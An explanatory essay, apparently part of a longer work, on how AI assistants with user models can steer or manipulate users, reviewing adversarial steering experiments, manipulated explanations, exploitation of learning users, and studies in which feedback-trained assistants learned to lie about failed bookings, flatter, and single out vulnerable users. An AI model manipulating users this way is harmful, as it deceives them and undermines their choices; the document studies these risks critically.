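An assistant that steers uses what the user sees or receives to move their choices towards a target, whereas a sycophantic assistant follows the user's view. A model of how the user learns makes steering easier, because it predicts how a result today will change the user's choice next week.

An assistant controls the quality of its own help, though not how the analyst's meeting goes. If it took more care over full drafts than over comments on outlines for the first few weeks, the analyst would learn that drafts work better. The analyst would be right about the help they had received, but the assistant would have caused the difference.

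### Teaching, persuading and manipulating

Three questions help to tell steering apart from other kinds of influence:

1. Whose goal does the influence serve?
2. Would the user object if someone told them about it?
3. Does it work by giving the user reasons, or by arranging rewards?

Teachers serve the learner's goal and can explain their methods without losing the learner's consent. They give reasons, or set up experiences that show how things really are. Persuaders may serve their own goals, but they state their reasons openly and the listener can reject them. The term "steering" describes only a method, so steering can serve anyone's goal. It can also overlap with teaching, as when Tian and colleagues' assistant exaggerated a robotic arm's drift so that people would notice it.

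Manipulation can be defined as influence that works through something other than accurate reasons and that the user would object to if told about it. It need not serve someone else's goal, since people can manipulate a friend for the friend's own good. Philosophers disagree about the definition, and other researchers use broader ones. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts manipulation by chat assistants into outputs that shape what users believe, patterns that prolong or repeat the interaction, and language that subtly steers users towards particular choices. Accurate answers also shape what users believe, so the first category needs a further test of what makes the influence wrong.

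Suppose a fitness app learns when praise is most likely to bring a runner back, and times its praise accordingly. If the runner asked for help with running three times a week, the app serves the runner's own goal, and the runner would probably not mind learning how it works. The app is steering the runner, since well-timed praise is not a reason to run, but it is not manipulating them. If the company instead timed the praise to increase subscription renewals, praising runners more often just before a payment is due, many would object even if they ran just as often as before.

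Other versions are harder to judge. A runner may agree to be motivated but object on learning that the app withholds praise after some good runs because unpredictable praise works better. The second question therefore has to cover the method as well as the aim. Praise can also give the runner a false reason to feel pleased, for example by saying that this was their best week when it wasn't, so the third question must also cover whether the reasons are accurate.

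Some users object when they notice sycophancy in a chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports comments from people who had noticed it. Some had stopped conversing with the assistant and used it only for practical tasks, and many believed that the flattery was a deliberate business decision. The comments cannot show how common such objections are, because they exclude users who didn't notice the sycophancy.

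### Equal rewards, unequal choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built a system that steers people. They first trained a recurrent neural network, the learner model, to predict people's choices from their earlier choices and rewards. They next trained a second system, the adversary, to set rewards for the learner model, scoring the adversary on how often the learner model behaved as intended. The adversary then set rewards for people, while the learner model tracked each person's history.

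In the first experiment, participants made 100 choices between two squares and saw after each one whether it had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it could not reward the target square more often. The learner model was built from the choices of 484 earlier players. The 157 new participants chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards ($p < 0.001$).

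The adversary could do this because people see a reward only if they choose the square that carries it. It assigned rewards to the target when the person was likely to choose it, and to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. In simulations, it often began with a run of rewards for the target. Once the learner model was reliably choosing the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards while that square was not being chosen, and rewarded the target only occasionally.

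The greedy learner from an earlier section, who counts results, shows why the order of rewards matters. Suppose the target gives rewards in rounds 1 to 25, the other option gives them in rounds 26 to 50, and neither does after that. Starting from a uniform prior, this learner will choose the target 98 times out of 100. By the time the target's record is bad enough for the learner to try the other option, that option has stopped giving rewards. People explore more than this learner, which makes them harder to steer.

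The 70% figure shows that the adversary influenced people's choices, but steering them did not necessarily reduce their rewards. Each square carried a reward 25 times, so someone who always chose the same square would have earned 25 rewards whichever it was.

The adversary also depended on having the right user model, so a wrong model limits steering as well as help. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against simulated learners that used a prediction-error rule. Those learners chose its target 73% of the time, but the learner model based on people chose it only 58% of the time. When the adversary trained for people was used against the prediction-error learners, they chose its target 55% of the time.

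In the second experiment, participants pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 rounds. This adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and received no information about how a particular person was responding. It put more of the rare symbols near the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake. The 139 participants who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, a small increase over the 9.5 made when the order was random ($p < 0.001$).

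The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the participant received 20 units and could invest any part of them with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to repay. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

The profit-seeking version, tested on 209 people, earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. It repaid generously at first, then sharply reduced its repayments, and gave nothing back in the last round. The fair version, tested on 155 people, left a significantly smaller gap in earnings than either the profit-seeking or the random partner.

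The fair version also began by winning people's trust. If a participant invests fewer than 5 units, they keep more than 15 and the adversary receives less than 15, so no repayment can make their earnings equal in that round. The adversary therefore had to encourage larger investments first. With an investment of 10, it receives 30, and repaying a third leaves both players with 20. Both versions used generous early repayments to increase later investments and differed only in how they then used the participant's trust.

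These experiments show that a system can learn from ordinary behaviour how to influence new people's choices. They are weaker evidence of how strongly an assistant could steer someone in daily life, because participants played for a cent per reward and had no other source of information about the squares. The adversary also controlled every reward, whereas much of the analyst's reward depends on colleagues. The comparison with 50% doesn't show how much the adversary gained from tracking individuals, since a fixed schedule can steer some learners too.

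In other ways the laboratory restricted the adversary, which had a tight budget, a short game and a rule that it must treat the options equally. An assistant may have years of daily use and no such rule. Usage logs could supply the data to train a learner model, but they usually lack the rewards that the laboratory's model received as input.

### Altered explanations

An assistant can also steer a user by changing the reasons it shows. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) had people use advice from an AI system in four tasks, which were to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. Each recommendation came with an explanation that showed a score for how much each feature of the case, such as age or education,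 had contributed.

Li and Yin used decisions by 272 people to train a small neural network for each task. It predicted the decision from the case $x$, the recommendation $y$ (either $+1$ or $-1$) and the scores $e$, and was right 65% to 79% of the time. They then searched for new scores $e'$ that would make a chosen decision $\hat d$ as likely as possible:

$$\max_{e'} P(\hat d \mid x, y, e') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i e'_i\Big) = y$$

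The condition keeps the explanation consistent with the recommendation, which does not change. The search needs only a model of how people respond to the advice, not access to the AI system that gave it.

In the harmful version, the altered scores pushed people towards biased decisions, such as judging that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not. Li and Yin compared false positive and false negative rates between groups. In three of the four tasks, people who saw altered scores made significantly less fair decisions on one of these two measures than people who saw genuine explanations. A helpful version steered people towards the decision favoured by a statistical combination of human and AI judgement. It significantly improved accuracy in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

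People rated altered and genuine explanations similarly for usefulness, transparency, trust and other qualities. Li and Yin conclude that people generally did not notice anything wrong. The ratings are only indirect evidence for this, because each person saw one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with. Someone might also find a score odd and still rate the explanation as useful.

Even the helpful version gave people false information, since the scores no longer described what had influenced the recommendation. A user might value the extra accuracy and still object to the method. It also isn't enough to ask whether influence works through reasons, because the altered scores worked only by looking like reasons.

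### Exploiting a learner who has nothing to regret

Game theorists ask how much someone can gain from knowing another player's learning rule. They often assume a no-regret learner, whose average regret per round falls to zero over time, even if someone chooses the rewards to mislead it. Regret is how much more reward the learner would have earned by always choosing the one option that was best in hindsight.

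The Stackelberg value is the most a player could earn per round by committing openly to one strategy and letting the learner choose the best response. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, in some games, a player who changes strategy over time can earn more than this from learners who favour whichever option has the best total so far. These extra gains are impossible if the learner has only two options, or if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

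*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives an example of how the exploitation works. In each round, a provider chooses one of two settings and a user chooses option L, M or R. The user then sees the reward each option would have given. Each cell of the table lists the user's reward, then the provider's.

| Provider's choice | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
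| Setting 2 | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

With a fixed mix of settings, the provider cannot earn more than 0 per round on average. If setting 2 is more common, the user learns to choose M, and the provider loses 2 every time. If setting 1 is somewhat more common, the user learns to choose R, and the provider loses more under setting 1 than it gains under setting 2. If the provider uses setting 1 almost always, the user chooses L and the provider earns nothing.

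Now suppose the provider uses setting 1 for 100 rounds and setting 2 for the next 100. The user soon settles on L, whose total rises to 10 under setting 1 and falls to 0 within ten rounds of setting 2. By then R's total is 0 and M's is −90, so the user moves to R. The provider earns 2 in each of the remaining 90 rounds, which averages 0.9 per round over all 200 rounds.

By the usual measure, the user has no regret, because their total reward is 0 and choosing M or R throughout would also have earned 0. But in the 90 rounds when they chose R, M would have earned them 90. Swap regret, a stricter measure, includes this loss because it compares each option with the alternatives over only the rounds when the learner chose that option. Hartline explains that a learner who keeps swap regret low starts a new record after moving to R and quickly notices that M is better.

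Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run from a learner whose average swap regret falls to zero. According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), no other learning rule does at least as well as this learner's against every opponent and better against some. However, Hartline notes that this protection can take a long time to appear and some games with private information require stronger conditions.

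The result for two options is consistent with the experiment with the squares. Without the limit of 25 rewards, the adversary could have rewarded the target every time, and that fixed strategy would have been enough to make participants choose the target nearly every time.

Protecting each learner separately may not protect them as a group. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show that the owner of an online marketplace, who knows more than any of the sellers, may be able to exploit them jointly even if each one has low swap regret. They also construct learning rules that prevent this, but these require computing, in every round, a set of strategies from which no seller would gain by deviating. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can guarantee both joint protection and low regret in every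 game.

It is unclear how much of this applies to people. The exploited learner in the example gives old results the same weight as new ones, whereas people tend to favour recent results. A user who quickly forgot the first 100 rounds would notice sooner that M had become the better option if they could see the reward it would have given, but users usually see only the reward from the option they chose. People who forget quickly may also be easier to steer in other ways, for example with a few good results just before an important choice.

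### Steering that nobody planned

An assistant can learn to steer even if nobody intends it to. Suppose developers train it to maximise expected approval over a conversation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, m_t)\right], \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, m_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is what the user believes and wants, $m_t$ is the assistant's message, $r$ is the user's approval, and $f$ describes how the message changes the user. Training can increase total approval either by finding better answers for the user as they are or by finding messages that change the user into someone who approves more easily.

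Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to demonstrate the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the users' positive and negative ratings. The model learned to respond to a failed booking tool by claiming that the booking had succeeded or by discouraging the user from booking.

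The clearest case of steering involved simulated users who were undecided about whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated later messages higher. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic, but it shows how an assistant can learn to change what users do in ways that raise its later ratings.

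In another test, only 2% of users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour. The assistant learned to recognise these users from cues about their character and behaved appropriately with the others. This let it gain their approval without losing anyone else's. If it had treated all users alike, the gain from one user in 50 would have had to outweigh the losses from the other 49. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change.

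The remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task it replaced lies with subtler attempts to talk users out of booking.

Companies have since reported the effects of training on real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta researchers trained a model to predict which answers would receive a "Love" reaction, then used its predictions to train an assistant. Love reactions rose by 28% in live tests, but the training led to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it flattered users, and later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down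 ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems with Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when polite flattery is common, so a model trained on these ratings learned to favour flattery. Users also often left early clarifying questions unrated and rewarded the final answer, so the model favoured long answers over questions. This second bias could matter more for learners, because an assistant that stops asking questions is less likely to notice that the user hasn't decided yet.

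After one version trained on such signals failed, Nie and colleagues stopped using them as a direct training target and used them only to help select example answers. The product's overall aim remained engagement. In week-long tests, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, and the depth of engagement rose by up to 19.4%.

People spend more time with a better product, so higher engagement does not show that an assistant manipulated anyone. These reports show that the incentive Williams and colleagues studied exists in real products, and that developers have encountered some of its milder effects. They do not establish whether training on real reactions also teaches assistants to single out vulnerable users.

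### If all help influences people

One reply to these concerns is that an assistant can't avoid influencing what the analyst learns, because it has to put one option first and decide which of the analyst's mistakes to mention. This is true, so an objection to steering can't rest on influence alone. Whether the influence is acceptable depends on the standard one applies.

If influence is judged by whose goal it serves, it is acceptable when the assistant would do the same if only the user's interests counted. Opening with a full draft because the analyst has a deadline meets this standard, but doing so because drafts use more paid credits does not. An assistant's claim to be acting for the user's good is weak evidence that it meets the standard. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models write out their reasoning, the models almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to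 the user's well-being.

If the standard is whether the user would object, influence is acceptable when the user would still agree to it after learning its aim and method. But steering can change a learner's answer. After six months of getting careful drafts and careless comments on outlines from the assistant, the analyst may sincerely prefer drafts and have no objection. Asking before the steering starts would be a better test, although an analyst who has tried neither option may not know what they would be giving up.

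A standard based on how the influence works would let an assistant change a user's choices only through accurate reasons or a fair trial of the options. The analyst's preference for drafts fails this standard, because it might disappear after a few weeks of equally careful help with outlines. But the standard is too strict on its own, because it would also rule out the well-timed praise that the runner asked for.

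Game theorists use a different standard, calling a learner manipulable if someone can gain more by changing strategy over time than by committing to a fixed one. By this standard, a provider that never changes its policy does not exploit users' learning, even if the policy is bad for them. For example, an assistant that always recommends its owner's products would meet the standard, though it could still mislead users.

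The fair version of the trust game meets some of these standards but not others. Its aim was equal earnings, which many participants would probably have accepted. But the partner gave them no reasons and changed its repayments over time to influence how much they invested. If fairness justifies this, participants should at least be able to say beforehand whether they want such a partner.

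## What an assistant may and may not do with such a model

The analyst has asked for a full draft nine weeks in a row and now asks for a tenth. The assistant's user model gives a fair chance that the analyst would prefer outlines after a few weeks of using them. The assistant could send the draft, suggest an outline, or hold something back so that the analyst learns more. Even a perfect prediction of how the analyst would change does not settle which of these is right:

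1. An assistant should serve what its user wants.
2. What a learner wants and believes depends partly on what the assistant shows them.
3. Different responses can therefore lead to users who want different things, and each of these users may judge a different response to be best.
4. "Serve what the user wants" then does not determine which response is right.

The argument is weakest when the assistant changes only the user's beliefs. If the analyst's taste is fixed but unknown, the analyst simply knows more later on, and the assistant can aim for the options' actual rewards. The argument is strongest when experience creates the taste, as ten visits to the opera might, but an assistant rarely knows which case applies.

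Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the argument a formal version. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice with situations $s$, actions $a$ and a reward for each step. They add the user's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the user evaluates a step. The assistant's action can change both the situation and the user:

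$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The same step then has a different reward $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ under each $\theta$, so anyone adding up a plan's rewards must first choose which $\theta$'s evaluations to use. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single plan is best under every $\theta$ the user could reach.

Suppose the analyst has ten reports left to write. Under a deadline outlook, they value a week with a draft at 2 points and a week with an outline at 0. Under a craft outlook, they value a week with a draft at 0 and a week with an outline at 3. The analyst starts with the deadline outlook and switches permanently to the craft outlook after two weeks of outlines.

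| Plan | Judged by the starting outlook | Judged each week by that week's outlook | Judged by the final outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten drafts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ten outlines | 0 | 24 | 30 |
| Five drafts, then five outlines | 10 | 19 | 15 |

The starting outlook favours ten drafts, while the other two ways of counting favour ten outlines. The last two columns also rely on the assumption that a point means the same under both outlooks, which is hard to justify when the outlooks disagree about what matters.

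### Present wants

An assistant that serves a user's present wants respects the user's authority over their own work. It can also observe a request, whereas it has to guess at anything deeper. The standard of serving present wants has two formal versions.

In one version, the assistant evaluates everything that follows by what the user wanted at the start. Because it ignores later wants, it has no direct reason to change them, but it can keep the user from outgrowing the original ones. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

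An assistant can also cause a user to lose the wants it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant serving his initial ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep him in that life, even though he would lose 10 points per period by his new standards.

The other version scores each moment by what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time do roughly this. In their main example, Bob would never want to see conspiracy theories, but he would always want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing them scores −100 the first time, judged by the original Bob's preferences, and +100 each time after that, judged by the converted Bob's. If doing nothing scores 0, converting Bob gives a higher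 total from the third step on.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of wants and an irreversible change between them. If the user's average reward after the change is higher than any the assistant could achieve without it, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. The analyst's reward is 2 points a week lower for the first two weeks after switching to outlines and 1 point a week higher after that, so switching increases the total reward when more than six weeks remain.

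Planning over a shorter period would stop the assistant from converting the analyst, but it wouldn't remove all influence. A recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. An assistant that does only what the analyst asks this week would also never offer the trial that could show the analyst whether the request suits them.

### Later wants

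People often understand an experience better afterwards. An analyst who has used both methods can judge them better than one who has used neither, which is a good reason to give the later judgement more weight.

However, the assistant can help produce that judgement. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction learns that calming her worries works better than encouraging healthy habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

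Training on users' ratings is similar, because people rate an answer after it may have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues connect this to sycophancy and deception in language models. Later approval is a good standard when the user has had a fair trial and a poor one when the assistant arranged the trial to win approval, but the approval may look the same in both cases.

### Wants endorsed on reflection

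Under a third standard, the assistant serves the wants a user would have with accurate information and time to think. This standard works best when the user has a false belief. If the analyst avoids drafts because they wrongly think drafts misstate the figures, the assistant should not protect that mistake. The standard also explains what went wrong with Alice, since she would probably reject her new habits if she saw how she had acquired them.

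The formal version evaluates every step using one privileged state $\theta^*$. Someone has to choose $\theta^*$, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence can seem desirable when the numbers stay the same but the story changes. If Bob dislikes opera instead of conspiracy theories, and would love it after some exposure, many people would welcome the influence that seemed objectionable before.

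Reflection may also have more than one outcome. An analyst who thinks about deadlines first and then skill might reach a different view from one who considers them in the reverse order. Even if $\theta^*$ is chosen correctly, the user may not keep those wants. Derek, for example, might endorse poetry on reflection and still come to hate it.

The practical danger is that an assistant has only a prediction of what the user would endorse, and it can justify almost any action with a favorable enough prediction. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

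### No influence at all

If designers can't say which influence is legitimate, they could try to rule it out. One formal version requires the user's wants to develop exactly as they would have if the assistant had done nothing:

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the assistant's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. This gives strong protection against manipulation. But in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only policy that counts as optimal. A tutor could not do its job under this rule, because teaching changes students. It is also unclear what inaction means for an assistant the analyst already uses every week, since refusing to answer would change the analyst's habits too.

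Carroll and colleagues propose a weaker rule that allows influence if every version of the user would be at least as well off, by their own standards, as without the assistant:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged under $\theta$. Suppose a week of writing alone is worth 0.5 points to the analyst with the deadline outlook and 1.5 with the craft outlook, or 5 and 15 points over ten weeks. Ten drafts fail the test because the craft outlook gives them 0. Ten outlines fail because the deadline outlook gives them 0. Five of each pass, with 10 and 15 points.

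Plans with three or four drafts also pass, and the rule doesn't determine which is best, because a different plan is best under each outlook. If writing alone were worth a little more under either outlook, the range of acceptable plans would shrink and could disappear. Carroll and colleagues found this in several examples, including Bob's, where doing nothing is the only policy that passes. They suggest that designers in that position consider whether to build the system at all.

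### Possible ways out

If the user's cognitive state becomes part of the situation, one fixed reward function can cover every case, but Carroll and colleagues argue that somebody still has to decide how that function weighs Bob before his conversion against Bob after it.

The examples are tiny and their numbers are invented, but this matters less than it seems because Carroll and colleagues use each example only to show that an objective can fail. The examples don't show how often failures would happen with real users. They also assume full knowledge of how the user's wants change, which no assistant has.

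A different response is to give up on a formula that combines a person's wants over time. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and two co-authors argue that an assistant should follow norms that suit its role and that the people affected could agree on. Doctors and teachers also change what people want, and professional norms restrict how they may do it without settling which wants are the true ones. This fits the earlier paper's remark that people usually help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. The approach depends heavily on who writes the norms, and at present the companies that sell assistants write most of them.

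### Developers' published rules

Anthropic publishes *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) and uses it to train its assistant Claude. The document distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their final goals, and also considers their unstated standards, autonomy and well-being. It accepts reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but that changes if they have said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest.

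This is mainly the reflection standard, limited by respect for the user's present decisions. Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude may voice concerns about how a user wants a bug fixed but should still try to fix it that way. They reject optimising for engagement, and describe manipulation as corrosive and moralising as disrespectful. But the exception for reasonable inference leaves room for judgement in the cases that matter here. For example, an assistant could infer from nine requests for drafts that the user is harmfully dependent on it, or that they have a settled preference for saving time.

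OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec*, ruled out using the company's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy in its October 2025 version. OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that made human agency one of its five central values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

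Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the prohibitions are unchanged and quotes the new text on reflection. The assistant should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and may raise these points, for example before the user sends an angry email. But it should not act on a guess about what the user would conclude as if the user had already decided. This addresses the main danger of the reflection standard, because the assistant may ask a question based on its prediction but the user still makes the decision.

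Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new Spec that resembles Alice's case. A user has asked the assistant to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate cake. The assistant asks once whether they want to make an exception, and places the order if they confirm. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the assistant doesn't ask for confirmation. Asking about the cake respects the earlier request insofar as that request was about impulses. It would not satisfy Alice, who wanted to be refused however firmly she later insisted.

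The new Spec also limits what an assistant may do with a user model without telling the user. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), an assistant helping someone compare job offers may use priorities they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows them these assumptions and lets them correct them. Clubic reports that a user known to be a committed Democrat should still receive both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless they ask for a partisan view. That rule would prevent some of the selective use of evidence that misleads Chandra and colleagues' simulated users.

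Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for teaching little about hard cases, because several considerations point to the same answer. In the sweets example, for instance, the user stated both the goal and the exception. The assistant has much less information when helping an analyst who has never said whether they want to learn.

In 2025 OpenAI introduced study mode for ChatGPT, Google introduced Guided Learning for Gemini, and Anthropic made a learning mode available in Claude. All three tutoring modes respond with questions and smaller steps instead of going straight to a finished answer. Because the user chooses the mode, the assistant has to guess much less about what they want. The modes don't help people who would benefit from them but never think to switch them on, or people who switch them off whenever the work becomes difficult.

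### Stated policy and measured behaviour

A published rule is evidence of what a company intends. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always follow the document, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI said its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

Measurements of behaviour are scarcer. Researchers at Anthropic analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. According to a summary of their paper, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, they found such signs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common.

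The study's scale, as Anthropic describes it, rates the potential for distortion from none to severe. It treats reliance as something that can make distortion worse, not as harm in itself. These ratings don't establish that a user's beliefs or values changed. Rating single conversations would also miss the gradual influence that a learner model makes possible, where each of fifty drafts is harmless but the analyst eventually stops considering anything else.

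### European law

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some influence regardless of a company's own rules. The relevant bans, in Article 5, have applied since 2 February 2025. The ban on manipulation has four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its objective or its effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
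- The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it still requires the material distortion and the significant harm.

The words "objective or effect" mean that a regulator need not prove that anyone intended to distort behaviour. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 extend the ban on manipulation to systems that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone planning it. An assistant that learned to deceive users because deception raised its ratings could therefore fall under the ban. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban, which is persuasion that is transparent and respects the person's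 autonomy.

The harm condition excludes most of the steering described in this account. An assistant that took less care over outlines so that the analyst would keep paying for drafts might well be using a deceptive technique, but leaving the analyst with a somewhat worse way of writing reports is unlikely to count as significant harm. Inexperience is also not on the list of vulnerabilities. A system that used signs of financial distress to sell someone a ruinous loan would be a much clearer case. The EU's older rules on unfair commercial practices can cover some milder cases, because they protect consumers' economic decisions without requiring significant harm.

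Data protection law restricts the user model itself. The General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences, behaviour or performance at work. A stored estimate of what an identifiable analyst wants and can do fits that definition. The company responsible needs a legal basis for keeping the estimate, must collect no more data than its purpose requires, and must take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate. The analyst can ask to see the data, have errors corrected and, under certain conditions, have it deleted. They can also refuse profiling for direct marketing unconditionally.

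The restriction on purpose is especially important for models of learners because they record what a person can't yet do. Suppose an assistant estimates a 25% chance that the analyst can build an argument unaided, and uses the estimate to choose its comments. If the employer used the same estimate in a performance review, that would be a new purpose and would need its own justification. The Regulation also gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which could include refusing someone a promotion.

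### Paternalism

The main objection to acting on a learner model is paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing a person's choice for their own good. An assistant that shortens the analyst's draft so that they practise more is paternalistic, even if the practice helps.

The assistant may be wrong, since it has no information about the analyst's calendar, health or plans to leave the job. The objection still has force when the assistant is right. Adults are entitled to decide which skills to neglect, and being managed by a system that puts its judgment above theirs can be insulting even when the results are good. An assistant with many users would also apply its idea of self-improvement to all of them.

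An assistant can use a learner model without overriding anyone if it discloses what it has inferred and leaves the choice to the user. For example, it could tell an analyst, "You have used full drafts for nine weeks and have not tried comments on an outline. Would you like to?" This would influence the analyst, but so would saying nothing.

Disclosure is a good defence only if the user can refuse easily and without any loss. Repeating a question every Monday puts pressure on the user. Disclosing an inference can also influence the user, since an analyst told that they are "a full-draft person" may start to behave like one. Consent is also weaker when the assistant helped to form the preference behind it, as with the analyst who had seen only careful drafts and careless comments.

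That defence does not apply to covert methods. If the assistant deliberately sends a weak draft and presents it as its best work, it deceives the analyst about the help they are getting and gives them false evidence about how useful drafts are.

### Models that users can inspect and correct

Disclosure works better if users can look at the model whenever they like. Researchers have studied such models in teaching software for decades, calling them open learner models. The simplest form is a skillometer, a set of bars showing the system's estimate of how well the learner has mastered each skill. Kay's *Learner Control* describes a more demanding form, the scrutable model, which lets learners see both the system's conclusions about them and how it reached those conclusions.

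A bar labelled "prefers full drafts: 90%" would be open but not very informative to the analyst. A scrutable version would add that the analyst requested drafts nine times, that the assistant offered a draft first each time, and that it never offered comments on an outline. The analyst could then see that the 90% is weak evidence of whether they prefer drafts to comments on an outline.

Kay gives several reasons for such access. People should control their personal information, and they can catch mistakes when a system infers too much from too little. Programmers may take more care if they know that learners will see the result. Access may also help people reflect and plan. And it may prevent what Kay calls hunting, in which the user tries to work out how the system behaves while the system keeps changing as it models the user. Hunting resembles the problem of users who exaggerate their reactions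 to teach an assistant. A user who can correct the model directly has less reason to exaggerate.

However, large learner models are hard to read and may use terms the learner does not know yet. Kay gives the example of a mathematics student who finds an entry for "minuend", the number from which another is subtracted. Kay recommends overviews, explanations of terms, and a way to try changes and undo them. An analyst could set the model to "wants to learn" for a week, see how the assistant's help changes, and switch back.

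A user's correction is also limited by what the user knows. If the analyst changes "prefers full drafts: 90%" to 100% without having tried an outline, the assistant has learned how the analyst sees themselves but not which method suits them. It should act on the correction, since the analyst is entitled to decide, but store it separately from evidence about results.

There is limited evidence that access improves learning. In 2001, Kay listed evaluation as an open problem. Noh and colleagues, reviewing later research, report that giving learners a say in what to practise can increase engagement and reflection, but that control alone rarely improves results and can make them worse if learners get no guidance. They also found that limiting choice helps learners with poor strategies, but they tested this in simulations rather than with people.

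The TalkTuner study let people see and change a chatbot's assumptions about them, and it gives some evidence that this access exposes errors and bias. It didn't measure whether anyone learned more, so the case for inspectable models rests more on fairness and accuracy than on proven gains in skill.

### The tenth draft

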